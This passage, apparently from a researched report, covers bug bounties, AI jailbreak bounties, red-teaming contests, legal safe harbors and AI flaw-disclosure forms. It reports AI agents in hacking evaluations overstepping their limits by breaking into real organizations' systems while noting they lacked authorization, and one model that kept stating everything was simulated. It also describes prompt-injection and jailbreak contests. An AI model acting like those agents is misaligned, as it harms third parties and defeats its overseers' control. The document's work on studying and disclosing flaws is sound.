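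The new rewards apply to reports made from 27 July 2026. GitHub (2026) pays much more to members of an invitation-only VIP program, and a researcher can qualify with enough findings at any one level of severity:

| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

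According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every level and moved its top rewards to its VIP program. The public reward for a critical flaw had been $20,000 to $30,000 or more. GitHub (2023) had described the VIP program as already five years old.

GitHub also lets newcomers send at most four reports to the public program until they have a good enough record on HackerOne. If 1% of someone's reports are valid, the chance that at least one of the four is valid is about 4%. For a careful researcher whose reports are valid half the time, it is about 94%. The limit therefore does little harm to careful newcomers, though people who send junk may be able to get around it by opening new accounts.

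The higher VIP rewards usually don't encourage newcomers to save their worst flaw until they qualify. Someone with one critical and two high-severity flaws would earn $50,000 by reporting the critical one first, if GitHub admitted them immediately. Reporting it last would earn them $40,000 at the minimum VIP reward. Saving the critical flaw pays off more clearly for someone who can qualify with seven low-severity flaws, but the limit of four reports makes qualifying that way slower.

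### Apple's limit on open reports

In June 2026, Apple limited how many new reports a researcher can have open at once and added a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Apple blamed the growing volume of AI-generated reports. Its rules also allow it to stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days if the researcher repeatedly submits AI findings without checking them. After more than two of these pauses, Apple may remove the researcher permanently.

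The limit also stopped some reports that seem to have been sound. Bynario, a security company with seven employees, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. MacRumors reports that one exploit could have given an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario had sent Apple eight reports in 2025, one of which led to a patch, and five more in 2026 before reaching the limit. Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times looked into the case.

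Apple says researchers can easily request a higher limit. Neither MacRumors nor 9to5Mac reports whether Bynario had asked for one. Removing the limit could also delay sound reports, because reviewers would have to find them among the junk. Cluley (2026), in *Apple's bug bounty program is drowning in so much AI slop*, warns that Apple could miss serious exploits that way. But a limit on open reports affects a productive researcher as much as a careless one. GitHub's limit seems better designed because it depends on the quality of a researcher's earlier reports.

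### Paying for attacks on AI models

An AI company's security bounty pays for mostly the same kinds of flaws as any other software company's, such as one that exposes users' data, while a safeguard bounty pays for jailbreaks. In 2023, OpenAI said model safety issues didn't fit a bug bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

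OpenAI and Anthropic now run safeguard bounties with much narrower targets. Both want universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful questions, and both test them on questions about biology. OpenAI's test has five questions, and a winning prompt has to get answers to all of them without triggering the company's moderation. This makes it fairly clear who has won, but the flaw is no easier to fix.

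| Program | What it pays for | Highest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Flaws in products such as ChatGPT | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |
| Google AI | Attacks that, for example, change or leak a user's data | $20,000 before bonuses | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
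| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. Critical flaws in its main products normally earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Well-written reports earn more, as do researchers at higher levels of a loyalty program. Like GitHub, OpenAI pays for quality, but it raised its ordinary rewards while GitHub cut them.

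In July, OpenAI made the program permanent and doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Google's AI bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google thinks a bounty is the wrong format for problems with a model's content and wants people to report them through its products.

A third OpenAI program covers misuse that doesn't count as a security flaw, such as a prompt injection that makes a user's AI agent leak private information. An agent is a model that can take actions like browsing the web or sending e-mail. OpenAI (2026) requires such an attack to work at least 50% of the time. A forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, calls this far too strict, because an attack that rarely works can still do great damage. An attack with a 10% success rate, tried on ten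 agents, has about a 65% chance of working at least once.

But a company also has to confirm the attack. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the difficulty of telling a false report from a fault that appears once in a hundred tries. To have at least a 90% chance of seeing the attack work, a reviewer needs 4 tries if it succeeds half the time, 22 if it succeeds 10% of the time, and 230 if it succeeds 1% of the time. Lowering the required success rate to 10% therefore seems practical, especially if software can repeat the test, but accepting any attack that had worked once would be much harder.

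The forum post's author also notes that the OpenAI program had paid for only six reports, with a recent average payout of $250. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but suggests that too few people may have known about the program or that OpenAI may have been avoiding payouts.

### Who sees the winning attacks?

In an ordinary software bounty, researchers can often publish once the vendor has fixed the flaw. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants from revealing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, though Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) places all prompts, answers and findings under a confidentiality agreement.

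Contests can spread the results more widely. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, relaunched its public Arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Contestants use prompt injection to try to take control of AI agents in simulated environments, so a successful attack shouldn't harm anyone.

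The original Arena, launched in 2024, was open to almost anyone with a knack for it, and its best contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards.

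Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that in an earlier public contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. The study of the contest by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) had coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI testing institutes, so the results reached competing companies as well as governments. Contestants had less freedom to share, since the rules of the older Gray Swan Arena normally barred them from discussing jailbreaks until it had awarded all the prizes in a challenge.

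Sharing attacks is useful because an attack on one company's model often works on another's. In an analysis described by NIST, attacks from a Gray Swan contest that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A researcher who wins Anthropic's bounty may therefore know how to break a competitor's model too, but would need Anthropic's permission to warn the competitor. Microsoft, by contrast, released the attacks from its own prompt injection contest as a public dataset, *LLMail-Inject* (2025).

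## When is testing without an invitation allowed?

Researchers can usually take apart a product they own, but testing somebody else's server without permission may be a crime even if they only want to help. American prosecutors and many companies have promised not to take legal action against well-meaning researchers. Each promise binds only whoever makes it, and many include little about AI models. The developer of a hosted model can also stop a researcher by closing their account, without going to court.

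### Three legal risks

Ana's request for invoice 1042 might count as unauthorized access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a jury convicted Robert Morris for his worm, makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer without authorization. Owners can also sue under it, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Good intentions may not help Ana, because the court that upheld Morris's conviction required proof only that he meant to get in. She could say that she didn't expect to see the first invoice, but that excuse wouldn't work if she went on to open invoice 1043.

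Copyright law creates a different risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. The rule can therefore apply even to a device that the researcher has bought. Suppose Ana buys a lamp and decrypts its software to look for flaws. She hasn't entered anyone else's computer, but the manufacturer might still be able to sue her unless an exemption applies.

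She may also have agreed to terms of service when she opened an account. If she breaks them, the company can close the account or sue her for breach of contract. AI companies' terms often forbid jailbreaking, so studying jailbreaks may itself break the contract.

### What American prosecutors have promised

In May 2022, the Department of Justice for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, the researcher must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and must try to avoid harming anyone. The findings must be used "primarily" to make that kind of product, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner isn't acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

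"Solely" is a strict requirement, since hackers report many motives in surveys. Someone who tests a server for fun has presumably still accessed it solely to test it, but a prosecutor might disagree. "Primarily" is looser and seems to allow researchers to also want a bounty or a conference talk.

Under the policy, prosecutors should concentrate on people who had no right to use a computer at all, or who were allowed to use one part and knowingly entered a part that was off limits. Its example of an off-limits part is other users' e-mails, which are similar to other customers' invoices. This is another good reason for Ana to test the flaw with two accounts of her own. Using a program to collect every invoice would prove the same flaw but be much harder to defend.

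Under the Justice Department's charging policy, breaking a website's terms of service, embellishing a dating profile or checking sports scores at work isn't enough by itself for federal charges. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* connects these limits to *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police officer who took money to search a database. The Court held that he hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database.

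But the policy has no effect on civil lawsuits, so researchers can't treat it as a firm assurance, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws. And the department can replace it, as it replaced its 2014 policy. The main safeguard against a careless prosecution is that federal prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone.

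A 2025 bill in Congress would raise the penalties under the act and add one for conspiracy. Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, told Security Magazine that broad and ambiguous hacking laws already discourage good-faith researchers. His company sells their services, so he has an interest, but his argument makes sense. A researcher can't know in advance how a prosecutor will judge her motives, and heavier penalties would make the consequences of guessing wrong more serious.

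### Copyright exemptions and European law

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. The Federal Register (2024) records that nobody opposed renewing the exemption for good-faith security research. Supporters mentioned work on voting machines, smartphones and devices that the financial industry relies on. The exemption should let Ana decrypt her lamp's software to look for flaws. Other laws still apply to her, and someone has to request the exemption's renewal in the next round.

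The Office also renewed exemptions for "jailbreaking", which here means removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone, smart television, voice assistant or router. These exemptions are unrelated to jailbreaking a chatbot, which means getting it to answer forbidden questions.

Since 2023, Belgian law has let people test a system without the owner's consent if they mean no harm, go no further than necessary, and promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They need the center's agreement before they publish, which rules out full disclosure. The statute protects researchers more firmly than a prosecutor's policy does, but it applies only to systems in Belgium.

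### What one company can promise

Longpre and colleagues drafted a model safe harbor for AI companies that addresses all three legal risks. The company declares good-faith research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, promises to make no claim under section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will say publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. The authorization may matter most, because liability under the Act depends on whether access was authorized, and an owner can authorize access to its own computers.

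But the company can't authorize access to anyone else's computers. Suppose Ana's web shop adopts this text and she tests its chatbot, which uses an AI developer's model on a cloud company's servers. The shop has agreed to the test, but the developer and the cloud company have promised her nothing, and either could block her or take her to court. The shop's promise doesn't bind prosecutors either. Its written permission would make it hard for them to show that she broke into the shop's computers, but it wouldn't cover the other two companies' computers.

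A company may also keep the right to decide who qualifies. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who finds something embarrassing to the company therefore has little assurance that its promise will protect them.

### Losing the account

Longpre and colleagues compared how seven AI developers treated outside testers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some had safe harbors, but these mostly covered ordinary security flaws. They could protect someone who found a way into other people's accounts, but not someone who got a chatbot to produce hate speech. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety, though it remained unclear what this covered.

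The researchers knew of good-faith testers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have a way to appeal.

The artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work and found that it did. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can quickly cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and opening new accounts is difficult when a company also blocks credit cards and e-mail addresses. In its terms, Midjourney warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

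Southen was in an awkward position, because the only way to show that the program copied protected images was to make it copy some. (Southen is also a coauthor of the paper, so this is one side of the story.)

A ban can hurt a researcher more than a criminal, because the researcher may need the same account for years of unrelated work, while a scammer may be able to switch to another company's model. Researchers also have few other ways to study a hosted model, since its answers appear in private conversations and not on a public page. Many therefore preferred Meta's open-weight Llama models, which they could run themselves. This is safer for researchers, but it doesn't help people who use a hosted product with different flaws.

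Testers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose less sensitive topics, waited to see what others got away with, and sometimes shared results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who wanted the policies to change. The authors also kept most of the suspensions anonymous to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check how common or justified they were. But the conversations left out people who had been too worried to start testing, so the evidence may also understate the problem.

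The paper's main proposal was to add a "technical safe harbor", a promise not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers. A company could let universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, then give those researchers traceable access keys. The organization that vetted them would be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could keep suspending accounts automatically but explain its decisions and offer a fair appeal. In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If they came across private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

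### Attackers who say they are researchers

Developers worry that attackers will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell the two apart without placing a heavy burden on the developer, but argue that a safe harbor should depend on what people do rather than who they say they are. Someone who steals data or breaks the disclosure rules would lose the protection, even if they claimed to be a researcher.

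This reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine the tester's conduct afterward, but less so for accounts, because a harmful answer can't be taken back. If a model gives someone instructions for making a weapon, discovering a month later that the person wasn't a researcher doesn't help much.

Appeals have a similar problem when researchers are rare. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts for jailbreaking, 20 of which belong to researchers, and everyone appeals, claiming to be a researcher. If the reviewers judge 90% of each group correctly, they restore 18 researchers' accounts and 98 others, so about 84% of the restored accounts belong to people who lied.

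Vetting people in advance could avoid most of these mistakes. If universities had vouched for 15 of the 20 researchers and for nobody else, the company could leave those 15 accounts open and reject every other appeal. But the other five researchers might include someone like Ana, who has no university to vouch for her. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies might accept only a few partners or exclude their critics.

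The danger depends on what the model can do. A company could reasonably allow people to test a chatbot for flattery or political bias, even if some of them are lying about their purpose. It has much better reason to insist on vetting people who ask about biological weapons.

### A copyright exemption for AI research

In 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for a section 1201 exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne and other groups asked that the exemption cover research on all kinds of harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office about the value of such research. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reports that the department has also worked on its own rules for outside testers.

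Opponents called the proposal far too broad. Groups that manage copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might cover those players too.

The U.S. Copyright Office refused the request in October 2024. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) calls the research important and probably fair use, but finds that section 1201 wasn't preventing it. Supporters had named three obstacles: account requirements, limits on how often people can use a model, and safeguards against harmful output. The Office doubted that any of these legally counted as a lock on a copyrighted work. A person who tricks a chatbot into giving a racist answer doesn't see its code and may never have direct access to the model.

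The Office thought the real obstacle was that companies controlled the servers and enforced their own terms. It quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal safe harbors wouldn't prevent account suspensions. The proposed wording was also weak because it required the owner's or operator's permission to test someone else's computer. Uninvited testers don't have that permission, and invited testers could rely on it without an exemption.

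The refusal was only a partial defeat for researchers. If the Office is right, those who jailbreak a hosted chatbot probably don't violate section 1201, so they don't need an exemption from it. But a court could disagree, and companies have other legal arguments. OpenAI, for example, answered a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

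Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to apply again in the next rulemaking if they could show that section 1201 was the obstacle to their research.

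### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibited jailbreaks. Both companies now pay for some of them, but their bounties are confidential and offer little help to researchers who want to test without an invitation and publish their findings.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorized research. The safe harbor provides much of the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted and extends it beyond ordinary security flaws. The announcement includes no specific promise to keep researchers' accounts open, though the exemptions from the terms might help.

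The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so if Ana's shop adopts it, she still has no promise from the developer of the chatbot's model. Adoption is also voluntary, so Anthropic's presence on HackerOne's customer list doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the safe harbor.

State legislatures have done even less for researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills from seven states, including four that had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in many of the bills include AI-assisted cyberattacks. None of the bills makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbor.

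Disclose.io is mainly concerned about people who use AI models to test other systems. An AI developer with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, even when the system's owner has agreed to the test. The review acknowledges that this is an inference. AI companies were already refusing many such requests before anyone drafted the bills, and the bills concern disasters that cause more than $1 billion in damage or dozens of deaths, far more harm than an ordinary test would cause.

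The wording of these laws could still affect authorized testing. A Michigan bill refers to any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't mention whether the system's owner agreed. California's law covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a test directed by a person, but perhaps not one in which an AI agent works alone on a system it has permission to attack. Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states, though a developer could still refuse an authorized tester.

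### When the tester is an AI model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test of their hacking skills, AI models had broken out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that noted they were probably going beyond the task and might lack authorization, but the break-in continued.

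The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. The company reached two of them before it published, and neither had noticed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in test runs that its first check had missed. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta also announced that a model had hacked another company during testing. Google made a similar disclosure.

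In Anthropic's tests, each model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave it access. A penetration tester's contract usually lists which systems are in scope, but these instructions didn't.

The models responded to this mistake in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it without checking whether this was permitted. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly stating that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model attacked a company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model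 usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had instead concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. The company also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

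Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Some evidence supports this. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 test with added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 mostly continued when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. OpenAI's agents had also considered the limits of their task but didn't always stay within them. So a list of permitted systems helps, but the test environment should also block everything else.

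Some tests need internet access, so testers can't always block it entirely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions in that test too, so a faulty connection can't explain every case.

A model also needs a way to stop or ask for help. A careful human who found that the practice target shared its name with a real company would probably phone the client. Anthropic's models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after trying and failing to abandon the task.

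The hacking law fits these cases poorly. Prosecutors could convict Morris because he meant to enter other people's computers, but nobody at the AI companies seems to have meant their models to do so. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be hard to attribute an AI agent's intentions to the company (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Michael Zweiback, a former prosecutor, thought the Justice Department could still act against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

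The affected organizations might also sue. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock the cage, though he wasn't sure the comparison was entirely fair. He expects the outcome of disputes to depend on what the companies knew about their models and what precautions they took. OpenAI called its models' behavior "unprecedented", but the next company whose models behave this way will find that harder to argue.

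## What counts as a flaw in an AI model, and where is it reported?

An AI model can harm someone without breaking a security rule, and the same bad answer can be a serious fault in one product and normal in another. Researchers therefore often use the term "flaw", which is broader than "vulnerability" and covers behavior a model's makers did not intend. No single organization handles reports of such flaws, and several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs. Since 2024, researchers have responded by designing shared reporting forms and writing their own disclosure policies.

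### Where software disclosure stops fitting

Suppose the assistant in Ana's web shop tells her that an ordinary desk lamp is safe to use beside a full bath. She wants to report this as she would the invoice flaw, but each step is harder.

Ana first has to confirm the flaw. The server showed her the stranger's invoice every time, but the assistant gave the dangerous answer only once in 20 tries. Suppose the developer says the model gets any safety question wrong at most 1% of the time. A model with a 1% error rate would make at least one mistake in 20 tries about 18% of the time, so Ana's one wrong answer is weak evidence against that claim. Three wrong answers would be much better evidence, because a model with that error rate would give that many in only about one test in 1,000. But if she had tested 100 questions this way and reported only the worst result, she would have had nearly a 10%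 chance of finding three wrong answers on at least one question, even if the developer was right.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, compare this to a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some spam, so reporting one missed message is of little use, but an easy way to get past the filter is worth reporting. They add that some failures are unacceptable even once. Ana could reasonably argue that advice likely to electrocute a customer is one of them.

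The developer also has to agree that the answer is bad. That is easy for an answer about bath lamps but difficult for one involving political bias or hate speech. Cattell and colleagues worry that a damning report may rest on unrepresentative examples from a system that works as intended, or that a company may reject a sound report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check.

It is also unclear whom Ana should tell. The shop runs the assistant, another company developed the model, other shops use the same model, and competing models may make the same mistake. At a 2024 workshop described by Princeton CITP, Carlini said that penetration testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that for AI models he wrote a paper and posted it online. When a flaw affected every company that used a model, he didn't know which ones he should contact.

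A programmer can fix the invoice flaw by adding the missing check. To fix the lamp advice, the developer may have to retrain the model. The new version may still get the question wrong, or the mistake may return in a later version. If the model is hosted, it may also change before anyone has looked at Ana's report, and then nobody can reproduce the answer.

Coordinated disclosure usually ends with publication after a fix, but releasing a corrected version of an open-weight model doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. Old copies of software also stay vulnerable, but their owners usually want the patch, whereas someone may keep an old model because it is easy to jailbreak.

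### Judging a model by its documentation

Cattell and colleagues propose defining a flaw as unexpected model behavior that falls outside the intent and scope stated in the developer's model card, a public document about the model. The intent is the model's purpose, preferably stated with numbers. For example, the developer of a program that detects malicious files might promise that it will flag at most 0.1% of harmless files and miss at most 10% of malicious ones. The scope includes known weaknesses that the developer can't or won't fix within about a year.

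A violent picture would therefore be a flaw in an image generator advertised as safe for children, but might not be one in a basic model sold to companies that add their own safeguards.

Under a procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure, the person who finds a flaw sends the developer a set of inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the model card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. Once the developer or the panel accepts a report, the developer keeps the examples and reruns them regularly to check whether the flaw has returned.

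The panel is probably the most useful part of the proposal. A researcher whose software report is rejected can publish a working exploit that others can try. But a claim that a model is biased is much harder for the public to check if only the developer has the data. The panel could look at that data without showing it to the finder.

One weakness is that the developer writes the model card, so it can avoid having flaws by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues suggest a "common use" clause to limit this. If enough people use a model for something, such as medical questions, that use comes into scope even if the developer never mentioned it. They don't specify how many people would be enough.

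### Two days at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this approach at DEF CON in August 2024. The target was OLMo, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organizers wrote a model card with claims they knew were too ambitious and invited hackers to disprove them. In two days, 495 people filed 200 reports, and the organizers paid $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

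The reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage. Typically, a hacker had found one prompt that got past the safeguards, which everyone already knew was possible. One working exploit is enough to prove a software vulnerability, so many of the hackers weren't used to collecting broader evidence. The organizers began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then sent in so many jailbreaks that the organizers stopped paying $50 for them after the first day.

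The rejections, and later the loss of the small rewards, frustrated one security engineer, but he kept talking to the reviewers and learned what they wanted. He earned $2,350, more than anyone could have made from a few lucky prompts. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

Another participant noticed that the model card seemed to endorse OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes invented case law. The organizers changed the card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues say this makes harm less likely among responsible users, but the model hadn't changed, so people who don't read the card could still get invented case law. Developers who can resolve a report by narrowing the card's stated uses have little reason to do the harder work of fixing the model.

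Some of the jailbreaks also had more to do with how the organizers had connected OLMo to a filter called WildGuard than with the model itself. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent OLMo an instruction to refuse but didn't block the answer. The organizers discovered this more permissive setting while reading reports, and the hackers couldn't see it.

Deciding what was harmful took a surprising amount of expertise. Some answers were dangerous only if the user meant harm, and some pictures of religious figures are taboo in one culture but celebrated in another. The reviewers consulted legal experts and checked whether chemical formulas described dangerous substances. They spent much of the event explaining in person what a good report looked like, which a company with millions of users could not do. This account comes from people who ran the event or worked on the model, though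 they are open about what went wrong.

### One form for every developer

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a standard report that a finder could send to any developer. As Longpre and Appel summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the report names the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy that the behavior violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to handle first. If the flaw is in the model's answers, the finder should also state how often it appears. Ana would give her exact question and the number of dangerous answers in 20 tries, so that a reviewer could judge whether the problem was rare.

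Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) proposes that researchers also follow rules of engagement, including doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly. In return, companies would offer safe harbor.

The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could help, including developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. It would also decide how long a sensitive flaw should stay secret. Majumdar and colleagues describe how organizations could subscribe to reports by tag. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a security agency to those tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

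With a center like this, Ana wouldn't have to work out who uses the shop's model. But the center would also hold a collection of unfixed flaws that criminals would want to steal, and each new recipient could leak a report. People from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which already sell reporting services of the kind the paper recommends, helped write it. Johnson adds that the paper urges governments buying AI systems to favor ones that outsiders have evaluated. That might persuade developers more than a well-designed form would.

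### FLARE-AI

In July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a free website that turns these ideas into a working form. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and compared 12 existing reporting systems. Seven of the forms illustrate how much they differ, counting FLARE-AI itself:

| Form | AI systems covered | Required fields | Total fields |
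|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | Any | 15 | 53 |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 |

Someone reporting one flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC has to fill in at least 30 required fields on four forms, many of them with the same information. Most forms record only the model's name, but developers told researchers that they also need to know its version and whether the finder used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

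Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and only one has guidance on sexual images of children. Even possessing such images can be a crime, so a well-meaning person could break the law by attaching them as evidence.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the answer to the third is yes, the website ends the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The first two answers determine which questions appear next. Ana would answer no to both, so she would skip the questions about attackers. She would have to complete six required fields and could fill in up to 30.

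The website then suggests recipients based on the systems she named, and she chooses who gets the report. It also produces a file that other organizations' software can read. By default, the website keeps no copy, so there is no central store of reports to steal.

So far, much of this is a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that, at launch, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the website produces a list of recipients and a report to download, which Ana would have to send herself. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing terms. But nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and most of the experts consulted came from North American and European organizations.

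If it succeeds, it could also make junk reports easier to send. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations can now take a day or more. That wastes good researchers' time, but it also discourages people who haven't checked their findings. If a bad report takes an hour to review and goes to 12 organizations, it wastes 12 hours. The experience of curl and Apple suggests this would happen quickly.

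### What developers will accept

A shared form helps little if the recipient doesn't want the report. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Ana's lamp report might meet the first condition but probably not the second.

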